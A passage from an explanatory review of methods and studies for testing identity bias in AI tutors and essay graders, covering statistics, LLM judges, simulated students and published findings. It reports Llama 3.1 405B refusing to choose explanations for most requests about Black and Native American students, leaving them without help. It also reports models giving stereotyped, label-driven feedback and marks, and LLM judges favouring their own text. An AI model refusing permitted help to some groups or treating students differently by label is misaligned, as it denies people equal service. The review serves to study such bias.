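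Taken literally, the formula can't measure the size of a gap between two groups. Each average is exactly one standard deviation from the middle, so mean absolute bias is always 1 and maximum difference bias always 2, whether boys and girls differ by a tenth of a grade or by three grades. (The other common definition of the standard deviation gives different constants.) Gupta and colleagues print the same formulas but report some maximum differences in grade levels, so they presumably didn't divide by the standard deviation there. Testers should also skip the division and report the plain gap. They can add Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation of individual replies, which doesn't have this problem. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

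**Log-odds with a prior** finds the words that distinguish one group's feedback from another's. Suppose a word occurs *y* times in the *n* words of one group's feedback. The prior adds *a* imaginary uses of the word and *A* imaginary words in total, both taken from the pooled feedback. The log-odds for that group is then

log((*y* + *a*) ÷ (*n* + *A* − *y* − *a*))

and the measure is the difference between the two groups' log-odds. Without the prior, a word that occurs three times in one set and never in the other would look infinitely biased. To judge how reliable the difference is, the tester divides it by its approximate standard error, √(1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)), to get a *z*-score.

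If "evidence" occurs 90 times in 10,000 words of feedback to English learners and 150 times in 10,000 words to other students, the prior is 240 uses in 20,000 words. The difference is −0.17 and *z* is −2.26, so the word is less typical of the feedback to English learners. Tan and colleagues kept words with *z* beyond ±1.96 and at least 30 uses. A prior this large pulls both groups towards the same average, so *z* varies less by chance than an ordinary *z*-score. If every use of a word were independent, fewer than one in a thousand words with no real difference between the groups would pass the threshold. But a model that uses a word once in a comment often repeats it, which makes chance differences larger. It therefore makes sense that Tan and colleagues then looked for words that stood out in more than one model.

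The method can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, but somebody still has to read the comments to see how the words are used. Tan and colleagues also use each list to score comments by the percentage of their words that are on it. If the same comments supply both the list and the scores, some of the gap in scores results from how the words were chosen. Choosing the words from comments on half of the essays and scoring the comments on the other half avoids this.

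**Embedding distance** compares whole replies. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, 3,072 of them in the test by Du and colleagues, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two such lists *u* and *v*,

cosine distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The cosine distance between two replies' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. It can detect differences that a rubric leaves out. But it doesn't show which reply is better, and it will register a difference between a reply that uses "she" and one that uses "he" even if their advice is identical.

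A permutation test checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. Du and colleagues pool the feedback on both versions of the essays, shuffle it into two artificial groups 5,000 times and compare the real average distance with the shuffled ones. Shuffling pairs comments on different essays, which should be much further apart than two comments on the same essay. Yet for unchanged essays sent twice to GPT-5 mini, the real average was 0.1610 and the shuffled one 0.1612. Such similar averages are hard to explain if the calculation compared the feedback on each essay with the feedback on its own repeat.

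A stricter version stays within each essay. The tester generates at least two replies per cue and computes

*T* = average distance between replies with different cues − average distance between replies with the same cue

The tester then shuffles the cue labels among the replies to each essay and recomputes *T*, repeats this a few thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the cue probably changed the feedback.

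**The rank-biserial correlation** works on paired differences, and it does have a direction. Suppose that five pairs of conversations give these differences in the share of turns with a useful smaller question, Emily's group minus Lucía's: +0.30, +0.20, −0.10, +0.40 and −0.25. Ignoring the signs, we rank them from smallest to largest:

| Difference | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
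| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to *W*+ = 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, and those of the negative ones to *W*− = 1 + 3 = 4. Then

*r* = (*W*+ − *W*−) ÷ (*W*+ + *W*−) = 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47

A value of +1 would mean that every pair favoured Emily's group, −1 that every pair favoured Lucía's, and 0 that the two directions balance. Pairing removes the difficulty of the task from the comparison, and ranking stops one extreme conversation from dominating the result. But ranking loses the size of the gap, since five differences of 0.001 in the same direction also give an *r* of 1. A tester should therefore report the average difference alongside *r*.

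Five pairs are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for an *r* of 0.47. If the label had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. In 14 of them, or 44%, *r* is at least as far from zero as it is here. Even if all five differences had the same direction, the probability would be 2 in 32, or 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Zhao and colleagues use, does this calculation for any number of pairs.

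### Many comparisons, and averages that are never zero

Zhao and colleagues test five tutors in three subjects on four kinds of identity, with five scored judgements per turn. That makes 300 combinations, not counting the separate comparisons among three income levels. At a 5% threshold, about 15 of the 300 would look significant by chance even if no tutor were biased.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 comparisons, only a *p*-value below 0.0025 counts. The false discovery rate correction, which Gupta and colleagues apply, is more lenient. In its usual form it puts the *p*-values in order, compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes. If the two smallest are 0.001 and 0.004 and the rest are above 0.05, it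 accepts both, while Bonferroni accepts only the first. Bonferroni suits a claim that would delay a release. The false discovery rate correction is better for a first search, in which missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm.

Neither correction helps with averages of absolute effects, which audits often use to sum up a tutor in one number. Dropping the signs keeps a gap against girls in one subject from cancelling a gap against boys in another, but it also keeps gaps produced by chance from cancelling.

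The size of this effect for *r* follows from its definition. With *n* untied pairs and no bias, *W*+ − *W*− is the sum of the ranks 1 to *n*, each with a random sign. Its average is zero and its variance is 1² + 2² + … + *n*² = *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6. Since the ranks add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, dividing by the square of that sum gives

variance of *r* = 2(2*n* + 1) ÷ (3*n*(*n* + 1)), or about 4 ÷ (3*n*)

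If a quantity is roughly normal and centred on zero, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average |*r*| with no bias is therefore about 0.92 ÷ √*n*.

| Untied pairs | Average absolute *r* with no bias | Range that contains 95% of *r* values with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.12 | ±0.29 |
| 150 | 0.075 | ±0.18 |
| 272 | 0.056 | ±0.14 |
| 500 | 0.041 | ±0.10 |
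| 907 | 0.031 | ±0.08 |

Zhao and colleagues treat an |*r*| of 0.10 or more as meaningful in practice and average |*r*| over several measures or kinds of identity. To save money, they ran GPT-5-mini on 272 maths problems and 150 each in physics and chemistry, but ran the other tutors on 907 in maths and 500 each in physics and chemistry. In physics, chance alone would therefore give GPT-5-mini an average |*r*| of at least 0.075, nearly twice the 0.041 for the others. Averaging over more measures doesn't lower these figures; it only makes the average vary less around them. Ties raise the chance level further. If 90 of the 150 pairs show no difference, it is between 0.10 and 0.12, depending on how the ranking treats ties.

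The tester can fix this by building the comparison from the test's own data. The tester flips the signs of all the differences in about half the pairs, chosen at random, recomputes the average |*r*| and repeats this a few thousand times. Flipping all of a pair's measures together preserves the links between them. The real average is evidence of bias only to the extent that it exceeds the simulated averages.

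Maximum difference bias needs the same treatment, because the largest of many gaps is large by chance. If the group averages are equally noisy and there is no bias, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about twice as wide for five groups as for two. So a tutor can look more biased by race, with five groups, than by sex, with two, merely because there are more groups.

Confidence intervals should narrow as the number of pairs grows, but those reported by Zhao and colleagues don't. An *r* of −0.038 from 907 maths problems has an interval from −0.154 to +0.077, and an *r* of +0.039 from 150 chemistry problems has an equally wide one, from −0.077 to +0.154. Intervals calculated by resampling the pairs should be much narrower for the maths problems. The reported widths track the size of *r* almost exactly, regardless of the number of pairs, so readers can't use them to judge which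 gaps are real and which are noise.

### Checking an LLM judge

People can score a few hundred replies but can hardly score the tens of thousands of turns in a large test, so most large tests use an LLM judge. Before anyone relies on the judge, it has to score a sample that people have scored independently with the same rubric.

In the check by Zhao and colleagues, three researchers labelled 180 tutor turns without knowing which tutor had written them or which group the student belonged to. Agreement was good. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.81 and 1.00 among the three researchers and between 0.79 and 1.00 between them and the judge. In the worked example of a disagreement, the judge gave credit for a smaller question even though the tutor answered it in the same turn. Zhao and colleagues argue that this error inflates both groups' scores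 equally and so creates no gap, but that holds only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups. If it does so more often for English learners, this error will hide the difference the test is meant to detect.

Some arithmetic from Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes this precise. Let θ be the true share of replies with a useful question, *q*₁ the judge's chance of recognising one and *q*₀ its chance of correctly rejecting a reply without one. The share that the judge reports is

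*p* = θ × *q*₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*₀)

If the judge makes the same errors for both groups, the reported gap is the true gap times *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. With *q*₁ and *q*₀ both at 0.9, a gap of ten points shrinks to eight, which is tolerable. Unequal errors are much worse:

- **A hidden gap.** The true shares are 60% for Emily's group and 50% for Lucía's. The judge wrongly credits 10% of the empty replies in Emily's group but 26% in Lucía's, and it reports 58% for both.
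- **An invented gap.** The true share is 60% for both groups. The judge recognises 90% of the useful questions to Emily's group but only 80% of those to Lucía's, perhaps because their wording is simpler, and it reports 58% and 52%.

With a sample that people have labelled, the tester can estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ and solve for θ:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. For a bias test, the sample has to be large enough to estimate the judge's errors separately for each group. In Fiedler's comparison of two models on biology questions, the judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and a correction that assumed equal errors gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The same arithmetic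 applies to comparisons between groups of students. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals without a correction missed the true value every time when the judge was substantially biased.

Repeating an LLM judge's scoring cannot replace human labels, because a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also reports that judges tend to favour their own text, which is a reason not to test a tutor with a judge built on the same model.

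Human raters have limits too. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), an audit of programming tutors, three teaching assistants rated 200 responses. They ranked the tutoring strategies the same way the LLM judge did but differed from it in leniency, and agreement among the three was only fair. Leniency matters less in a paired test, because if a judge is equally generous to both groups, the extra points cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Weak agreement among people is a harder problem, because if teachers can't agree on whether a reply is useful, no judge can be shown to be right about it. In that case, the tester should choose a more concrete question.

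### What simulated students can stand for

Testing a tutoring conversation requires a student who replies, unlike testing a single comment on an essay. Zhao and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B to play an unmotivated student who makes mistakes and often asks for the answer. This makes it practical to run thousands of conversations without exposing children to a tutor that may be biased. In the main test, the simulated student has no demographic label. This is a sound choice because a model told to act as an English learner might perform a stereotype, and the test would then measure the tutor's reaction to that stereotype.

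Even with the same instructions, a simulated student soon behaves differently from one conversation to the next, because its second message depends on the tutor's first reply. A small early difference, whether from the label or from chance, can grow over ten turns. Repeating tests with unchanged prompts is therefore even more important for conversations than for essays.

The bigger problem is that simulated students don't learn as real students do. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gave models a wrong answer that came from a known misconception, then gave them feedback. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B, the model that plays the student in *EduFair-Bench*, switched to the right answer 73% of the time when the feedback addressed the misconception, 68% when it addressed a different one and 59% when it only said that the answer was wrong.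 For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 96%, 94% and 93%. The paper concludes that the models drop the misconception at any sign of correction and solve the problem themselves. A likely reason, given in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned.

Simulated students can hide a tutor's bias, which is a serious limitation in a bias test. Suppose a tutor gives precise help to Emily's group and a vague "try again" to Lucía's. Real students would probably suffer from the vagueness, but simulated ones would mostly recover, and their final answers would make the tutor look fair. A tester can score what the tutor does in these conversations but shouldn't treat the simulated student's success as a sign of learning.

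Simulated students also write differently from real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated turns with those of real middle-school students in online maths chats. When the real student made an error, models given ordinary prompts made the same error only about 1–3% of the time. With one prompting method, the simulated turns averaged 10.89 words, against 4.11 for real students. When asked whether they were happy to enter their answer, a model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." and the student wrote "yes". In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), fifteen trainee teachers who practised on a simulated fifth-grader reported that it sometimes seemed to be "talking too much" or "being too smart". Earlier research cited in *StudentSim* (2026) found simulated students too attentive and emotionally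 flat.

Differences between simulated and real students may hide a tutor's bias or distort it. A tutor might be patient with a polite, fluent student and much less so with one who types "idk" four times. If it treats groups differently only when a conversation goes badly, a cooperative simulator will rarely reveal the bias. Training can reduce some of these differences. Do and colleagues made simulators much more selective about which feedback they accept, and the trained models of Scarlatos and colleagues wrote more like students, although they still rarely made the mistakes real students would make. Scarlatos and colleagues advise checking any simulator separately for each demographic group and trying tools on real students before wide release.

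A tester who has transcripts of real tutoring, and permission to use them, can avoid much of the problem of simulating students realistically. The tester cuts each conversation just after a student's message, gives the tutor the same history under two different labels and compares only the next reply. The student's words are then real and identical in both copies, so a gap between the replies doesn't depend on how well a model imitates a student. Simulated students are still useful for testing how differences build up over a conversation, which this method can't show.

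## What tests of feedback and marking have found

Testers can study comments on a finished essay without a simulated student by giving a model real student work, changing the identity cue and comparing the comments. *Marked Pedagogies*, the source of several comments quoted earlier, is probably the fullest test of this kind.

### One added sentence

Tan and colleagues took 600 eighth-grade essays. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each played a middle school English teacher and commented on passages from every essay. The researchers then repeated the request with one sentence about the student added to the prompt. Using log-odds, they looked for words that became more or less common, and kept those that stood out in more than one model. This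 is a selection from their lists:

| Sentence in the prompt | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The student does not meet academic standards in this class." | "exceeds academic standards" | spelling, error, unclear, proofread | potential, compelling, nuanced, depth |
| "The student has an English language learner designation." | no sentence | vocabulary, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
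| "The student has a learning disability designation." | no sentence | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, compelling, argument |
| "The student is Black / African American." | "White" | powerful, excellent, systemic, stereotype | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| "The student is Hispanic / Latino." | "White" | English, vocabulary, family, cultural | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
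| "The student is Asian." | "White" | respect, academic, polished, culture | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| "The student is female." | "male" | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, why, explain, data |
| "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." | "motivated" | let's, great, why, explain | enhance, clarity, structure, nuanced |

The comments fit these lists. An English learner received the comment "The correct spelling is 'technology'." A student described only as Hispanic got similar advice from Llama 3.3 70B, to use "standard English spelling and grammar", although the prompt didn't mention the student's first language. Feedback from GPT-4o to an Asian student included advice to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". A Black student received the comment "Your personal story is powerful!", while a White student's feedback from GPT-3.5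 included a warning against informal language and the first person, and a request for facts. The researchers chose these comments because they contain top-ranked words, so they show each pattern at its clearest rather than the feedback an average student would get.

Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. The word lists support this better for some labels than for others. For students labelled Black, words of praise became more common, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" became less common. But for students labelled unmotivated, the words that became more common included "why", "explain" and "specific", which a tutor would need to ask Lucía for her missing reason. One comment to a student labelled unmotivated opened cheerfully with "Interesting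 start!" and then gave useful criticism by asking for evidence from the article.

### How large the shifts are

To measure the shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated the percentage of words in the feedback that came from each label's list of 20, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Label | Share with no label | Change with the label | Change with the contrasting label |
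|---|---|---|---|
| Does not meet standards | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (exceeds standards) |
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | none tested |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | none tested |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

For an English learner the increase is 78%, or about four extra listed words in every hundred. For a Black student it is 180%, but the listed words only go from about one in 96 to one in 34, or about two extra in every hundred. Part of that increase comes from mentioning race at all, since "The student is White" also made the words on the "Black" list a third more common. The listed words' share is 1.5 percentage points higher with the "Black" label than with the "White" one.

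The achievement label "exceeds standards" removed more corrective words from the models' feedback than "does not meet standards" added. The models' default feedback, given to a student with no label, is therefore closer to their feedback for a weak student than to their feedback for a strong one.

These figures have the weakness described earlier, because the lists and the counts came from the same feedback. That largely determines the direction of the shift in advance, so only its size can count as evidence.

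The choice of words could account for part of the reported differences. By a rough calculation, if 1,000 words differed between two sets of comments purely by chance, the 20 that leaned furthest towards one set would together be about 11 standard errors more common in it. The shifts for English learners (about 27 standard errors) and learning disabilities (40) and the gap between "Black" and "White" (26) are much larger than that, so they are real. The gap between "female" and "male" is only about ten. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because the words had to stand out in more than one model, but the true gender effect could be a good deal smaller than the reported one.

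A more serious limitation is that the measure counts words, not criticisms. If "evidence" becomes less common, the model has probably stopped asking some students for evidence, but it could also have asked in other words or asked once instead of twice.

Tan and colleagues also ran the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of labels. Black names led to more of the words on the "Black" list, and names that were not white or not male led to slightly more of the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" words. These effects were small and often noisy. The students' real characteristics, which the models could only infer from the essays, had even smaller effects, often around a tenth the size of the labels' effects.

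It therefore matters which labels a tutor will receive. The Hechinger Report points out that teachers are unlikely to tell an AI system a student's race outright. An English learner or disability label is more likely to arrive with a school record, and those two labels produced some of the largest shifts. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) argues that although a teacher might also concentrate on grammar with a particular English learner, the teacher decides case by case from knowledge of the student, whereas the models apply the same pattern to everyone with the label.

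### Gender in the essay and gender in the prompt

All four of those models date from before 2025. Du and colleagues included newer ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment they left the prompt alone and swapped gendered words inside the essays. They changed male words to female ones in 300 essays, and female words to male ones in 300 others. In a second experiment, all 600 essays stayed as they were and the prompt described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one. They measured how far the feedback moved by embedding distance. The effect sizes are Cohen's *d*:

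| Model | Male words made female | Female words made male | John or Emily in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

Every model's feedback shifted when female words replaced male ones, but no model's feedback clearly shifted when the swap was reversed. Du and colleagues call this asymmetry striking and connect it with earlier findings that language models persistently treat the masculine as the default.

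The model receives the two versions of an essay in separate requests, so neither request shows the swap. The distance between the two comments is the same whichever version the student wrote. "Male to female" and "female to male" therefore describe how the researchers made the copies, and the asymmetry must come from the original essays or from the editing.

The printed examples suggest how this could happen. The male set includes essays about the Seagoing Cowboys, whose subject has a gendered name. After the swap, GPT-4o mini praised a student's passion for the "Seagoing Cowgirls", a group that never existed. In the example from the female set, a woman who is late for work does her hair in a driverless car, and the argument changes little if she becomes a man. If the sets generally differ in this way, the swap changed the topic of essays in the male set but only a detail of those in the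 female set. The GPT-5 mini results fit this explanation, since making female words male changed its feedback no more than sending unchanged essays twice did. Du and colleagues could test this by matching the two sets on topic and number of swapped words.

The experiment with John and Emily doesn't have this problem, because it paired every essay with every description. Three models responded to the stated gender and three didn't, though greeting the student by name could count as a response.

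Du and colleagues also examined the wording of feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They report that comments to girls were warmer and more directive ("Avoid overly complex sentences"), while comments to boys left more choice ("You could have used…"). The evidence that boys were given more choice is weak. GPT-4o mini used 28.0 choice-giving expressions per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so Emily got more of them than the student with no stated gender. The difference in how directly the feedback addressed the student was much larger. In Llama 3 8B's feedback, second-person pronouns rose from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words when the researchers replaced the male words in an essay with female ones. However, they sampled feedback that had already separated by gender, which probably exaggerates both differences.

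Stated gender had about a third as much effect on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as on its GPT-4o mini. This could be a sign of progress, but two small models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

### Marks for the same work

Marks are easier to compare than comments, and they have more direct consequences for students, as *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Melissa Warr of New Mexico State University and colleagues gave ChatGPT identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the writer. According to Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, students described as Black or White got similar marks, and both groups got higher marks than students with no description. But students described as coming from low-income families or public schools got lower marks than those described as affluent students at elite private schools.

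Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, describe a similar result from GPT-3.5 that surprised them. The mark rose when the prompt included "Black" and fell when it included "inner-city school". They suspect, but say they can't prove, that OpenAI had trained the model to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Mishra interprets the lower marks as racial bias resurfacing through cues that correlate with race. The marks could equally reflect bias about money or schools, and a test that changes only those cues can't distinguish between these explanations.

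The same group then tried a much subtler cue. For Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, a seventh-grader's paragraph about getting ready to study mentioned either rap or classical music and was otherwise identical. Five models marked each version 50 times. When readers objected that classical music might suggest intelligence or wealth and not race, the researchers repeated the test with country music. Their average marks out of 100 were:

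| Model | Classical | Rap, first test | Country | Rap, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

In the first test, all five models gave the classical listener a higher mark than the rap listener, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap was statistically significant. In the second, which compared rap with country music, three of the five gave the rap listener the higher mark. The two rap columns also show that such averages are unsteady. GPT-4o's average for the identical rap paragraph rose by 1.6 points between the tests, more than the 1.2 points that separated rap from classical in the first.

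The experiment supports the conclusion that some models in 2024 treated a fan of classical music slightly better. Warr and colleagues argue that the prestige of classical music itself has racial roots. That may be true, but it is a claim about history that goes beyond the experiment's evidence.

The clearest effect was in the comments. Claude 3 Opus wrote to the classical listener at a reading level of grade 9.2 and to the rap listener at grade 8.3. When country music replaced classical, the levels were 8.5 and 8.3. This gap was about three-quarters smaller, so most of the original gap depended on the mention of classical music. Mishra and colleagues state that every model showed the same pattern in reading level, but in their table, Gemini wrote more complex feedback to the rap listener.

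Some models have given a poorer student lower marks in maths, where there ought to be less room for bias. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes two sets of answers to six problems, with four correct in each. In one set the family shops at Whole Foods, drives a Tesla and goes to violin recitals. In the other it shops at Dollar General, drives a pickup truck and celebrates quinceañeras. Eight models marked each set 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the poorer student 10.2 points less out of 100 and GPT-4 Turbo gave 2.1 less. GPT-4o mini gave 1.0 more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

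The other five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed no difference because they gave full marks to both sets, even though a third of the answers were wrong. Their equal scores show only that they weren't marking the answers. The paper reports an effect size of *d* = −3.45 for Gemini, but its test statistic implies about −2.4. Both figures measure the gap against the tiny variation between repeated markings of one text, so they can't be compared with effect sizes calculated from the differences among real students.

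The materials may also contain a flaw. In the example printed in the paper, the richer student's answer is "$23.03" and the poorer student's is "$23.0". This could be a typing error in the summary. If the models saw it too, a strict marker would have had a reason to take points off the poorer student's answer. The data can't rule this out because there was only one pair of texts.

Details about a student's identity can also raise marks. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 teenagers an average of 2.2 points out of 100 higher when the prompt included details such as race, gender and religion. White students gained 1.7 points and Hispanic students 1.8, while the changes for Black and Asian students were not statistically significant. These figures fit leniency towards almost anyone the prompt describes better than they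 fit the paper's interpretation, which is that the models overcorrected in favour of marginalised students. Some of the details, including social class and religion, were invented for the study, so the result doesn't show how the models treat real students from those groups.

### Marks for real students

Another type of study leaves identity out of the prompt and checks whether a model marks some groups' real work more harshly than human markers do. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS did this with GPT-4o and more than 13,000 essays. According to The Hechinger Report, the penalty was larger for Asian American students than for any other group.

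Bias could explain this pattern, but a model could also produce it without responding to race. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average and still had the highest scores after the penalty, according to FutureEd, and the AI gave far fewer perfect scores than people did. If a model rarely gives top marks, the group that earns the most of them will lose the most points.

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o marked about 5,200 essays from 1 to 6 after seeing a sample essay for each score. As in the previous study, the model tended to avoid high marks. Its marks clustered around 3 and 4, and it never gave a 6. But its marks for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from those of human markers, and the differences for other groups were small or negligible. Economically disadvantaged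 students scored lower than other students (*d* = 0.38), as did English learners (*d* = 0.34), but the human marks showed similar gaps.

This is somewhat reassuring, but agreement with human markers is evidence of fairness only if those markers were fair. Burleigh and colleagues note that bunched marks cause another problem, because an excellent writer from a group that usually scores low may never get the top mark a teacher would have given.

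The tutoring charity UPchieve looked for bias before adding AI assessment to its service. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, it had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate each student's score on a standardised maths test from transcripts of sessions with human tutors. The gap between estimated and real scores did not differ significantly between racial groups for either model (*p* = 0.88 and 0.55).

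With so few students, this null result is weak evidence. UPchieve had 66 sessions, and the reported statistics imply that only 45 or 46 entered the tests, divided among five groups. A test of that size would miss even a difference that is large by conventional standards about half the time. On average, the models' estimates were least favourable to Asian students, and they were also lower for Hispanic students than for White students. UPchieve calls the results indicative, not definitive.

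Its staff learned more by reading the models' explanations. The models tended to accept students' claims that they were bad at maths, whether or not they were true. If modesty is more common in some cultures, this tendency could lower the estimates for students from those cultures without any racial stereotype, and a test that only swaps names or labels will not detect it.

The AI markers are also a weakness in all of these studies. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI scoring of short answers, reports that GPT models up to GPT-4.1, working from prompts alone, did far worse than the best systems of 2012. A marker that often misjudges the work adds noise to every comparison between groups, and a model that gives everyone full marks can't show a bias.

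### Where the results agree

The most consistent finding is that a stated label can change the wording of feedback on identical work. This happened in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested and in three of the six tested by Du and colleagues. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both DeepSeek models, gave John and Emily much the same feedback. Indirect cues have usually had smaller or less stable effects. The exceptions, the cowgirls and the Dollar General shoppers, come from tests in which more than identity may have changed.

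Mentioning a student's race has tended to raise the marks AI models give. Signs of a poorer family or school have lowered marks in some models, and many comparisons showed no difference. A buyer therefore can't assume that a biased AI marker will be harsh on the groups that usually suffer discrimination.

A model can give two groups of students equal marks and still teach them differently, so a school that checks only the marks can miss the difference. Claude 3 Opus gave fans of classical music and fans of rap almost the same score (81.0 and 80.8), but its writing to the two groups differed by almost a full grade level.

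The evidence is also getting old. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and no published test of feedback or marking appears to cover a model released in 2026. Newer models may well mark more accurately, which would remove some of the noise. But a developer or school will have to test for itself whether they still give an English learner grammar corrections instead of questions about her argument.

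## What tests of explanations, study advice and lesson content have found

An essay limits what a tutor can reasonably say about it. But when a student asks for an explanation of exchange rates or advice on which degree to choose, the model may have none of her work, so a label or a word ending can be most of the information it has about her.

### Explanations for a "low-income student"

Weissburg and colleagues tested this situation with two tasks on models from 2024. In the choosing task, the model received ready-made explanations of a subject, at three or five levels of difficulty and in random order, and picked one for "a low-income student", "a Christian student" and so on. They collected more than 17,000 explanations for this task. In the writing task, the model wrote its own explanation of one of 207 subjects, which ranged from science to plumbing and border security. GPT-4o, Gemini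 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B did all the tests, and six other models did some of them.

All the models treated some groups differently. The gaps were largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race. The bias scores behind this ranking have the flaw described earlier: as printed, the formula divides out the size of the gaps. The ranking would be weak evidence on its own, but a later study with a better measure found much the same.

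The direction of the gaps was less consistent. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave easier texts to students labelled female than to those labelled male, in line with the stereotype, but harder texts to physically disabled students than to able-bodied ones. When it wrote its own explanations, it gave disabled students the simpler ones. Gemini and Llama went against the stereotypes for every kind of label when choosing articles, but when writing explanations they also wrote more simply for disabled and low-income students.

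Some of this may be due to the choosing task. Many models failed the check with "beginner", "average" and "expert" students by picking texts that were too easy for the experts. GPT-4o said that "high-level" explanations suit advanced students best, perhaps confusing a difficult explanation with a general overview. The writing task passed the same check, with explanations rising from about grade 7 for a child to grade 20 for an expert, so its results deserve more weight.

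In nearly all the experiments, the results for the low-income to high-income labels had the same pattern as those for the beginner-to-expert labels. When the result for "expert" was oddly low, so was the result for "high-income". This shared pattern is stronger evidence than any single gap, and it suggests that the models treated having money much like having knowledge.

Some of the content was also stereotyped. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example about trading apples, and to a high-income student with one about international business and investments. Its explanation for a Christian student described plumbing as a way to look after God's gift of water. All the models often answered a "Hispanic" student in Spanish, although the request was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any text for more than 90% of the requests about "black" and "native american"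 students, but for fewer than 20% of the others. It may have learned to refuse as a protection against bias, but students in these two groups usually got no explanation as a result.

### Profiles of Indian and American students

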